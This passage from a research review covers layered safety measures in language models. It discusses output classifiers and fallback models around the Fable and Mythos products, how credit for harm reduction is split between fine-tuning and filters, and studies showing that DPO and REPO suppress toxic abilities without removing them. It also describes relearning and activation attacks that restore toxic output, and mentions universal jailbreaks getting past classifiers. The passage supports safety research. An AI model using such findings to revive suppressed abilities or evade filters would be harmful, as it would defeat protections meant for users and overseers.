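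Some filters are invisible to the user, who gets an ordinary reply. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, mention filters that rewrite an answer, and they test others that draw several answers from the model and pass on the one that looks least risky.

A developer can also change the answers users get without changing the main model. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more benign uses and then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Someone who asked Fable to interpret a blood test might have got an answer from the weaker model in July and from Fable itself in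 August. Anyone tracking the product's answers could have mistaken this for a change in the model.

### One model, two products

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos again share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card (the developer's report on its tests), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards. Since the weights are the same, any consistent gap between the two on the same test must come from what surrounds the weights.

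The earlier pairs show how large that gap can be. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity. Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks when Anthropic ran it in a mode that blocked requests instead of rerouting them. The filter accounts for the entire difference, though nobody tried to evade it in these tests.

The safeguards also affect harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the 5.1 versions, cites a footnote in Anthropic's results, according to which Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The post also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 safeguards ran on the fallback model, so the fallback's own safety training also matters for a product that reroutes requests.

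False alarms seem to be falling. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports Anthropic's figure that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe prompt.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says in one place that Mythos has "no safeguards" and in others that its safeguards are more permissive than Fable's. If Mythos does have some filters, the gap between the two models measures only the effect of Fable's additional filters.

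It also isn't evidence about toxicity, because the safeguards that differ cover cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. On the claude.ai website, safety instructions in the system prompt (text that the developer places before the conversation) improved the results. These instructions are another layer of protection, separate from both the model's weights and the classifiers.

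### Dividing the credit

Suppose a base model produces harmful output in 10% of cases. Fine-tuning cuts this to 2%, and a filter stops 90% of what remains, leaving 0.2%. Together they remove 9.8 percentage points, but how much of that we attribute to each depends on which one we count first.

| Order of counting | Credit to fine-tuning | Credit to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning first (10% → 2% → 0.2%) | 8 points | 1.8 points |
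| Filter first (10% → 1% → 0.2%) | 0.8 points | 9 points |
| Average of the two | 4.4 points | 5.4 points |

A developer could truthfully say that fine-tuning removed 8 points, and a filter vendor could truthfully say that the filter removes 9. Averaging each layer's reduction over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, splits the credit fairly in the sense that neither layer benefits from going first. Ratios avoid the problem in this example because fine-tuning makes harmful output five times rarer and the filter makes it ten times rarer, whichever comes first.

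This works only because the filter stops 90% of harmful output in both cases. Fine-tuning may remove the blatant cases and leave those that are hardest for a filter to catch. Suppose the filter catches 90% of the base model's harmful output but only half of the fine-tuned model's. The final rate is then 1%, the same as with the filter on the base model alone. Fine-tuning is therefore credited with no reduction if it is counted after the filter, but with 8 percentage points if it is counted first.

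For many purposes, the effect of one layer failing matters more than the split. In the original example, removing the filter raises harmful output from 0.2% to 2%, and calculating this requires no averaging.

### Why outsiders often can't separate the layers

A tester needs four measurements to do this calculation for a real product: the model with neither layer, with fine-tuning only, with the filter only, and with both. Sharma and colleagues report two of these, 14% for a fine-tuned model without the classifiers and 95% for the same model with them. A customer of a closed service usually gets only the measurement with both layers.

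Fine-tuning, the system prompt and a classifier can all produce a refusal in much the same words. If the model's weights are open, a tester can run it without the system prompt or classifier and see which refusals remain. Testing a closed service this way requires the developer's permission.

Developers can test a model without the safeguards placed around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it has in production. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. A customer testing the finished product might well find a higher refusal rate, but could not tell how much of the difference came from the safeguards. Some outside evaluators get more access than customers do. Anthropic engaged external testers to examine versions of Mythos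 5.1 with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

Even a visible fallback can mislead people. After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July, many users thought the model had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took a day to show that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Whether a limited filter can remove all harm

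Dutt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and filtering together can't bring harmful output down to zero. They assume that fine-tuning is "support-preserving", which means that any answer $y$ the base model could give to a prompt $x$ remains possible afterwards:

$$P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)>0\;\Rightarrow\;P_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)>0$$

They also assume that the tuned model has some chance of answering some prompts harmfully, and that the filter can query it at most $q$ times per prompt, for example by drawing $q$ candidate answers. Their proposition is that the share of harmful output after filtering, $\rho$, then has a floor:

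$$\rho\ge c_q>0$$

Taken literally, the proposition is too strong, because a filter that replies "I can't help with that" to everything makes no queries and lets no harm through. It needs a further condition, such as requiring the filter to pass on one of the model's own answers. A filter that recognised harm perfectly would then fail only when all $q$ candidates were harmful. If each candidate has an independent chance $p$ of being harmful, this happens with probability $p^q$. For $p$ = 2% and four candidates, that is about one in six million, so the floor exists but could be too low to matter.

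The assumption about fine-tuning is also easy to satisfy, because a transformer normally gives every token a nonzero probability. Even a model that had never read an insult could therefore write one, so we can't use support preservation to determine whether a model is suppressing something it learned.

Using cryptography, researchers can construct cases in which no filter with realistic computing power can distinguish harmful text from harmless text, although a stronger model with a hidden key can. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary harmful requests resemble these cases.

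Dutt and colleagues also measured how low filters could bring the share of harmful answers. They used cybersecurity prompts written to draw out harmful answers, along with prompts from a public set of unsafe requests, and allowed filters between 1 and 64 queries per prompt. The table shows the harmful share that remained after their simplest filter, which passes on the candidate answer with the lowest keyword-based risk score.

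| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

They describe this as a plateau above zero. The improvement slows, but going from 16 to 64 queries still removed two or three points for each of these models, which for the largest was a quarter of the remaining harm. The data don't show where the decline would end.

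Some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may be harmless. A keyword rule also made that judgment, with no human check, and it treated exploit terminology and step-by-step instructions as signs of compliance. It could therefore count a careful explanation of how to defend a website as harmful. Extra queries might never remove such errors. Dutt and colleagues say that their floors are not definitive lower bounds.

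Their filters are also much cruder than trained classifiers, so the 9% figure does not estimate how much gets past a system like Anthropic's. But Anthropic agrees with the general point. It thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be prevented completely, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale. Dutt and colleagues suggest that going further may require methods that change what a model can represent, but they did not test any.

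## Training models to avoid toxic continuations

Unlike a filter, fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could alter what the model represents. Lee and colleagues looked for such changes in GPT-2 medium after DPO. They concluded that training had taught the model to bypass the parts that produce abusive text, but had left those parts in place. A later study on larger models corrected their account of how the bypass works, but still found these parts almost unchanged.

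### Finding and avoiding the toxic vectors

Lee and colleagues used the toxicity probe to get a direction for toxicity in GPT-2's residual stream. They compared it with every value vector in the model and kept the 128 closest to it in direction. The closest match, in layer 19, promotes swear words. Others promote insults such as "idiots" and "smug", or sexual terms. Subtracting the layer-19 vector alone during generation cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while subtracting the probe direction cut it to 0.245.

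To fine-tune the model with DPO, the team needed pairs of clean and toxic continuations. They used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and let GPT-2 continue each one normally to get the preferred text. To get the rejected text, they used PPLM, the steering method that Gehman and colleagues had tested for reducing toxicity, but reversed it so that the probe shifted the model's activations towards toxic text during generation. This produced 24,576 pairs, although training converged after about 6,000.

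Toxicity on the 1,199 provocative test prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. None of the subtractions brought it that low, even though the team had set the subtractions' strength to give a similar perplexity.

Yet DPO barely changed the weights, with every set, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Instead, the toxic vectors' activations fell. The team also took 295 prompts that the original GPT-2 continued with one particular swear word, and converted the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities. A few MLP layers sharply raised that word's probability in the original model, but raised it far less after DPO.

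### The learned offset

A value vector's activation depends on how well the residual stream aligns with the matching key. The keys had hardly changed, so the residual stream must have moved:

$$\delta=x_{\text{DPO}}-x_{\text{GPT-2}}$$

Lee and colleagues measured this difference just before the MLP in layer 19 and found that it pointed in a consistent direction across prompts. The difference, which they call an offset, pushes the residual stream out of the region where the toxic keys respond.

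No single component supplies the push. Much of it comes from tiny changes $\Delta v_i$ to the value vectors in earlier layers, each multiplied by that vector's activation $m_i$:

$$\delta\approx\sum_i m_i\,\Delta v_i$$

Unexpectedly, most of these value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the offset. This is because GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, gives a small negative number instead of zero when a neuron (a key, its value vector and the activation that links them) does not respond to the input. Most neurons are in this state at any given token. Multiplying a negative activation by a shift away from the offset produces a change in the offset's direction, so thousands of apparently idle neurons each add a little to the offset.

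Tiny changes add up because most of them point in the same direction. The layers before layer 19 contain roughly 75,000 value vectors. If each pushed one unit in the same direction, the total would be 75,000 units. If they pushed in random directions, most of the pushes would cancel, and the total would be about 270 units, the square root of 75,000. The real total lies somewhere in between, since not all of the shifts agree.

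Small changes spread across many neurons alter the model's output on toxic prompts while leaving most of its other behaviour the same. This suits the DPO loss, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself.

When Lee and colleagues reactivated a few of the retained toxic vectors in the fine-tuned model, its toxicity score returned to 0.458. This shows that those vectors are enough to restore toxic output, but not that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by deactivating them. Amplifying the same vectors might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic, and the team did not report that control.

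### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this missing step in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* Their group is separate from the one behind DangerLens but includes Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study. They used the same 24,576 pairs to fine-tune GPT-2 medium and three newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Then, in each untuned model, they set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO works by damping these neurons, the patched model should produce about as little toxic text as the fine-tuned one.

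It was not. The team defined toxic neurons as the 256 whose value vectors lie closest to the toxicity probe. In GPT-2, patching them lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. Their share of DPO's effect is therefore

$$\frac{0.545-0.465}{0.545-0.210}=\frac{0.080}{0.335}\approx 24\%$$

| Model | Untuned | Toxic neurons patched | DPO | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
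| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Under a stricter definition, a neuron counted as toxic only if a language model judged at least one of its top ten words to be toxic. The share then ranged from 0.4% in Gemma, which had three such neurons, to 20% in GPT-2, which had 59.

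Lee and colleagues were still right to single out these 256 neurons, which account for 24% of the effect in GPT-2 but make up only 0.26% of its MLP neurons. But most of the effect in GPT-2, and nearly all of it in Llama and Gemma, depends on changes elsewhere in the model. Patching the toxic neurons alone could understate their role if they work mainly in combination with others.

The estimate depends on the method too. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, an earlier version of the study, put the share at 4.9%. That figure comes from comparing how much the neurons' contributions along the probe direction shrank, without testing the effect on the generated text. A change in one neuron can alter how later layers respond, and only patching captures this.

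### Four groups of neurons

DPO had slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the model. To see which changes mattered, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to toxicity:

$$c_i=m_i\,(v_i\cdot\hat w)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe direction, scaled to length one. A neuron adds to toxicity if its value vector points towards toxicity and its activation is positive, or if its value vector points away from toxicity and its activation is negative. For example, if $v_i\cdot\hat w$ is −2 and the activation is −0.10, the contribution is their product, +0.20. If DPO raises the activation to −0.08, the contribution falls to +0.16.

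The team uses "anti-toxic" for value vectors that point away from toxicity. When they reversed the sign of one in GPT-2, the words it promoted most included "damn", "darn" and "freaking". So an anti-toxic vector with a positive activation makes such words less likely, but it doesn't necessarily represent disapproval of them.

After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model contributed less to toxicity than before, while the rest contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancel out, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons whose contribution had fallen into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and the sign of its activation before DPO. They then patched the groups into the untuned models one at a time, so each row of the table adds a group to those above it.

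| Groups patched | Effect of DPO on activation | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxic, positive activation | Falls | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| + Anti-toxic, negative | Moves up towards zero | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| + Toxic, negative | Becomes more negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| + Anti-toxic, positive | Rises | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
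| DPO, for comparison | | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only toxic vectors with positive activations. In GPT-2, these account for 6.9% of the neurons whose contribution fell, while anti-toxic vectors with negative activations account for 50.9%.

Yang and colleagues describe the result of patching all four groups as matching or exceeding DPO. It exceeds DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral. In Llama and Gemma it falls slightly short, at 0.278 against 0.241 and 0.260 against 0.245, or about 85% and 94% of DPO's effect. (An appendix to the preprint gives Mistral's DPO score as 0.221 instead of 0.191, but the patched model is cleaner on either figure.)

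The change in toxicity score from one row to the next does not measure a group's importance, because it depends on the order in which the groups are patched. In Llama, the four groups contribute about equally along the probe direction, yet patching the first group lowers the score by 0.008 and patching the last lowers it by 0.113. Similarly, how much credit filters and fine-tuning each get depends on which we count first.

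#### Selecting the helpful half

I would expect part of this result from the way the team chose the neurons.

Yang and colleagues selected the neurons because their contribution to toxicity had fallen. Since the value vectors had hardly moved, a toxic vector could contribute less only if its activation fell, and an anti-toxic one only if its activation rose. Patching in only the helpful changes should lower toxicity, which Yang and colleagues suggest is why patching can beat DPO. Patching in only the harmful changes raised GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.853.

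In the appendix, Yang and colleagues report almost no correlation between the change in a neuron's activation and the toxicity of its value vector (0.004 or less in every model), and they call the shifts largely random. Purely random changes would also reduce the contributions of about half the neurons, and patching in only that half would probably lower toxicity. A useful control would apply random changes of the same size and select the helpful ones in the same way. Without it, the experiment shows that the probe direction strongly affects toxicity and that DPO's effect is spread widely, but it gives weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct parts of a mechanism.

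The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the team used three directions in GPT-2 (for strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms), about three quarters of the value vectors were toxic along at least one and anti-toxic along another. *Redefining Experts* likewise criticises methods that edit individual neurons for being unstable and dependent on context.

### Reproducing the effect without training

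If DPO works through many small shifts, making such shifts directly should have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues selected 55% of the neurons in each untuned model, favouring those most aligned with the probe, and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. The scores fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, all lower than with DPO. In Llama the score fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO.

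The edited models did worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences. Their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the real continuation, fell by 5% to 13%, while DPO left it almost unchanged. In Llama, however, DPO raised log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, so perplexity roughly doubled, from about 7 to 15. The edited Llama's log perplexity was 1.96. The value vectors in the DPO model still had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, so small weight changes don't guarantee that a model predicts ordinary text as well as before.

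The method also worked without a probe. The direction was instead the average vocabulary vector of five swear words minus the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Editing along it with the same settings cut GPT-2's toxicity to 0.282 and Llama's to 0.318. A direction built from these ten words can hardly capture contempt or veiled hatred, so much of the measured toxicity on these prompts probably comes from crude vocabulary.

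### Offsets and wrappers

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning tends to preserve old abilities, but by a different mechanism. In one experiment, they built a transformer that counts how often a certain letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another letter. In the fine-tuning data, the difference between the two counts was always the same. The model could therefore get the right answer by keeping its old count, $C(x)$, and adding the difference:

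$$\text{output}=g(C(x)),\qquad g(n)=n+q$$

Here $q$ is the fixed difference. A model that relies on this difference gives wrong answers on strings where it is not $q$. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. Wrappers often occupied only a few weights or neurons, and when the researchers pruned these, the model used its old ability again. A linear probe could also still read the old answer from the fine-tuned model.

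Wrappers and offsets both suppress an ability without removing it. A wrapper is concentrated in a few components, typically in later layers, while the offset is spread across thousands. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may explain the difference. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and DPO's comparison with the frozen copy discourages the model from moving far from its original outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it may make larger, more local changes.

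This remains a conjecture. The penalty restricts outputs directly and weights only indirectly, so a large local change that left ordinary text alone could also satisfy it. Lee and colleagues also used a learning rate of one millionth for roughly 1,500 updates, which would keep the weights close to their starting values even without a penalty. Yang and colleagues tuned a KL weight for each model, but to preserve language quality, not to test its effect on the mechanism. Training one model on the same pairs with and without the penalty would test this more directly. The objective clearly can matter, since *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO made small, diffuse changes, while its own erasure method made larger ones concentrated on toxic tokens in deeper layers.

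### Where toxicity is located

The most toxic value vector that Lee and colleagues found is in one of GPT-2's later layers, and Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity is generally larger in later layers. Both groups used a probe from the last layer, which may favour later layers.

*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compares activations on toxic and neutral prompts in five language models and finds that early MLP layers encode a disproportionate amount of toxicity, although the pattern varies between architectures. Its two methods, Meow2X and TRNE, use differences in activation to locate layers and neurons, then suppress them without retraining, either by scaling activations during generation or by making small edits to the weights. Beniwal and Singh report that toxicity fell consistently across two benchmarks and 90 configurations, while language quality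 was preserved.

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models to predict the toxicity scores of the prompt and the output. Information about toxicity peaked in the first third of the layers, where the correlation between predicted and actual prompt scores reached 0.83, and then declined.

These findings may be compatible with the GPT-2 result. Comparing toxic and neutral prompts shows where a model represents the toxicity of its input, while comparing value vectors with a last-layer probe shows where it makes toxic words more likely. Waldis and colleagues propose a similar division, in which lower layers build rich information about the text and upper layers turn that information into words.

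#### The choice of evaluator

Beniwal and Singh scored outputs with two safety evaluators and found that relying on only one systematically underestimates toxicity. Lee and colleagues used only Perspective, and Yang and colleagues used only Detoxify. On the same set of prompts, untuned GPT-2 scored 0.453 with Perspective and 0.545 with Detoxify. Both studies found that DPO more than halved the score, so that result is fairly secure, but finer comparisons are less so. For example, the 2.5% share attributed to toxic neurons in Gemma is based on a difference of 0.006 in the Detoxify score.

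A second classifier would help less if it missed the same kinds of toxicity as the first, as may be the case with Perspective and Detoxify. Both studies also trained their probes on Jigsaw's labelled comments, so the probe and the evaluator could both miss hostility that those labels don't mark.

### Information lost during detoxification

Waldis and colleagues also compared models before and after detoxification with DPO, and their result complicates the idea that detoxification changes little inside the model. Using probes, they could recover substantially less information from the detoxified models, particularly in the upper layers. But the loss extended to unrelated properties such as input length, which looks more like a general disturbance than a targeted removal of toxicity. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the weights have lost the information, as the RMU results showed.

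Instruction-tuned models, which developers train more broadly to follow requests, show a different pattern. On toxic prompts, their expected maximum toxicity averaged 0.33, compared with 0.62 for their base versions. Yet their activations held more information about the prompt's toxicity and less about the output's. Across models, those that encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly tended to produce less toxic output, with a correlation as strong as −0.89.

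Waldis and colleagues argue that this information helps models avoid toxic output. They tested this by skipping one layer at a time in OLMo, from layer 2 to layer 10, and toxicity generally rose. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so the experiment can't show that losing information about toxicity caused the rise. Removing only the probe's direction, as Elazar and colleagues did for parts of speech, would test the claim more precisely.

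### From continuations to conversation

The evidence for suppression is strongest in GPT-2, where the toxic vectors remained after DPO and still promoted toxic output when reactivated. The evidence is less direct for the three larger models. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in a model could bring them back. The claim about disruptions is a prediction, because their patching experiments altered the untuned models and did not test whether disturbing the fine-tuned ones made toxicity return.

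The artificial training pairs may also have shaped the mechanism. The researchers used PPLM to generate the rejected texts by pushing GPT-2 in the direction a probe had learned for toxicity, then used similar probes to analyse what DPO had changed. A model trained to avoid such texts is likely to move away from that direction. Human preference data covers much more, including false claims, dangerous advice and tone, and could produce broader changes. Neither study varied how much toxic text a model had seen in pretraining.

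Both studies scored short continuations of provocative openings. The training carried over to some extent from Wikipedia prompts to prompts from hostile web text, but the models did not have to answer questions or refuse requests. Constantly pushing a chat model away from crude words might help it decline to insult someone but make it worse at explaining a slur, and neither study tested this.

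## Erasing the internal difference between toxic and benign text

DPO left GPT-2's toxic value vectors nearly intact and shifted the activations away from them. A more ambitious approach is to train a model until its activations no longer differ between toxic and benign text. This should be harder to undo than a change in output probabilities, because a model's output can't depend on a difference that its activations don't encode.

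Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, tried an early form of the idea on BERT, which turns a sentence into a vector. They blanked out the most toxic words in each toxic sentence, such as "idiot", and took the difference between the vectors with and without those words. From thousands of such differences they extracted seven directions $v_j$, the toxic subspace, and removed them from every sentence vector $w$:

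$$\hat w=w-\sum_{j=1}^{7}(w\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

After the team removed the subspace, a classifier that had flagged 834 of 1,000 toxic online comments flagged none. Removing the same subspace also worked on Wikipedia discussion comments, where a separate classifier then flagged one toxic comment in 1,000.

But the classifiers were trained on the original vectors, and after the removal they labelled almost everything benign. New classifiers trained on the altered vectors might have detected toxicity from the remaining directions, but Wang and colleagues did not train any. They also did not study text generation.

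### How REPO works

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand and colleagues, February 2026) extended erasure to models that write text. Its method, Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization (REPO), uses the pairs that Lee and colleagues built for DPO. Each pair has one benign and one toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia prompt.

A small network called the discriminator reads the residual stream after the last layer, one token at a time. It outputs $q_t$, the probability that token $t$ belongs to a toxic sequence. Its loss on a sequence $s$ is the usual one for a two-way classifier:

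$$L_{\text{dom}}=-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t}\left[d\log q_t+(1-d)\log(1-q_t)\right]$$

Here $d$ is 1 for a toxic sequence and 0 for a benign one. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower this loss and the language model to raise it. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks allows both updates to happen in a single step. It passes activations to the discriminator unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the language model's weights move in a direction that makes the discriminator worse.

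The language model could defeat the discriminator by giving every token the same activation, which would also destroy its ability to write. A second term prevents this by comparing its next-token probabilities on benign sequences with those of a frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\frac{1}{|s_r|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi^t_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^t\right)$$

where $s_r$ is the prompt with its benign continuation. The language model's combined objective is

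$$\min_\theta\;\alpha L_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)L_{\text{dom}}$$

Since the first term holds the benign activations roughly in place, the toxic ones have to do most of the moving. (The team set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for GPT-2, but an appendix describes $\alpha$ as the weight on erasure, so it is unclear which term counted for more.)

REPO is closer to output training than its name suggests. The discriminator reads the layer just before the vocabulary scores, where the activation at one token affects only the prediction of the next token. Matching activations there makes the model continue after a toxic word as if the word had been harmless. The loss does little to directly lower the probability of the first toxic word, because the prompt produces the same activations in both sequences and the KL term also covers the prompt.

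### Results on three small models

The table gives average toxicity scores from Perspective. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method related to DPO, mainly works by making the rejected text less likely.

| Model and prompts | Original | DPO | NPO | REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, training distribution | 0.282 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 medium, training distribution | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.116 |
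| GPT-2 medium, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.206 |
| Gemma 2B, training distribution | 0.208 | 0.146 | 0.247 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.439 | 0.215 |

REPO clearly leads on text like its training data, but by much less on the provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-2 small scored 0.21 on those prompts with REPO and 0.24 with NPO. The same REPO setup scores 0.191 elsewhere in the paper, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 may not be meaningful.

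The models handled ordinary language about as well as before. GPT-2 small's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2, while its perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18.1 to 70.8. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 0.418 to 0.422.

The token-by-token design seems to matter. An earlier erasure objective, made for image classifiers, lowered GPT-2 small's score on the provocative prompts only to 0.375 and raised Wikipedia perplexity to 34.0. When the discriminator was given averages over several tokens, the internal changes spread to harmless words and the trade-off between toxicity and language quality got worse.

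### Relearning and other attacks

Sepahvand and colleagues then retrained the detoxified models on ten toxic examples for three epochs and tested them again on RealToxicityPrompts. The last column shows how much of the original reduction disappeared.

| Model | Method | Before | After | Reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| GPT-2 medium | REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
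| Gemma 2B | DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |
| Gemma 2B | REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |

Retraining on benign examples (1,000 according to the main text, 100 according to an appendix) raised REPO's scores by only 0.001. This is weaker evidence than it seems that little toxicity was left to revive, because the examples came from the benign half of the training pairs. The KL term had already taught the model to predict that half as the original did, so more training on it may have changed very little. Retraining on unrelated text, as in Doshi and Stickland's test, would have been a harder test.

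The REPO models also had the lowest toxicity under adversarial prompts and under an intervention on their activations, though on GPT-2 medium REPO's toxicity after the intervention was only slightly lower than DPO's (0.308 versus 0.315).

Some of REPO's durability could come from how far it moved the weights. The REPO paper cites evidence that unlearned models resist relearning better when their weights are further from the original, and REPO changed the weights more than DPO or NPO did. Its learning rate was also five times DPO's on GPT-2 medium and Gemma, and ten times NPO's on Gemma, which may be why NPO barely worked there. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the original weights would show whether erasing representations helps in itself. The study also doesn't include a model that never learned toxic language, so the relearning scores can't show how much REPO removed.

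### Erased or hidden from one probe

The activation intervention is the best evidence that some of the toxic ability survived. Without changing the weights, it restored a third of the toxicity that REPO had removed from GPT-2 medium. According to an appendix, the key and value vectors most aligned with toxicity also barely changed direction, with cosine similarities between the original and edited vectors very close to one. As with DPO, most of the change was in how strongly the model activated these vectors.

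Testing whether the last layer still encodes toxicity would require freezing the trained model and fitting a new probe. Sepahvand and colleagues did not do this, and older work with the same gradient reversal suggests that a new probe would still detect some toxicity. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, using dialect as a proxy. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the network was finished, reached 56.0%. On another task it reached 63.1%, against 71.5% without adversarial training. The training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's low accuracy suggested.

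One reason adversarial training can fail to erase information is that the network keeps changing its representation while the adversary is learning to read it. In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2018), an adversarial probe recovered its full accuracy once the researchers froze the network it had been competing with. They concluded that the network had kept shifting its representation without discarding the information.

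The discriminator may also learn a difference other than toxicity. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves for a simplified linear case that a probe can use features merely correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Training against such a probe can leave the concept in place, damage useful features, or both. REPO's benign and toxic continuations also differ in how they were generated. The benign ones are GPT-2's most likely words, while the toxic ones come from PPLM, whose steering may leave its own marks on the text. The lower scores on RealToxicityPrompts show that REPO affects more than those marks, but not how much of the training went into removing them.

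The discriminator's size also matters. GPT-2 small scored 0.240 on RealToxicityPrompts with a linear discriminator and 0.191 with the standard one, which has a hidden layer. A larger discriminator might detect differences that the standard one does not.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which is about explaining activations, gives examples of both hiding and removing information. The accuracy of existing probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but a simple mapping between the old and new activations restored it, so the information was still there. Under a different training objective, newly trained probes lost accuracy too. A claim that REPO erases the difference between toxic and benign text would need evidence that newly trained probes also lose accuracy.

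### Larger models

The REPO experiments used base models of at most 2 billion parameters, and the team excluded instruction-tuned versions. Related methods work on somewhat larger models. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) find one toxic subspace for a whole model and remove it from the MLP weights without retraining. This reduced Qwen3-14B's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.469 to 0.214 and raised its perplexity from 9.67 to 10.14. Removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity at 0.473. However, they chose the directions by counting how many of the words each one promotes appear on a list of bad words, so the method may not reduce politely worded hatred.

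Other results are weaker. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters so that toxic text no longer activated the toxicity direction in nine layers. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24%. In Llama, probes from different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, so the direction found in one layer is often a poor predictor of the direction in another. This casts doubt on whether a discriminator on the last layer alone would remove toxicity from a large model, though REPO has not been tested at that size.

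### The cost for recognising abuse

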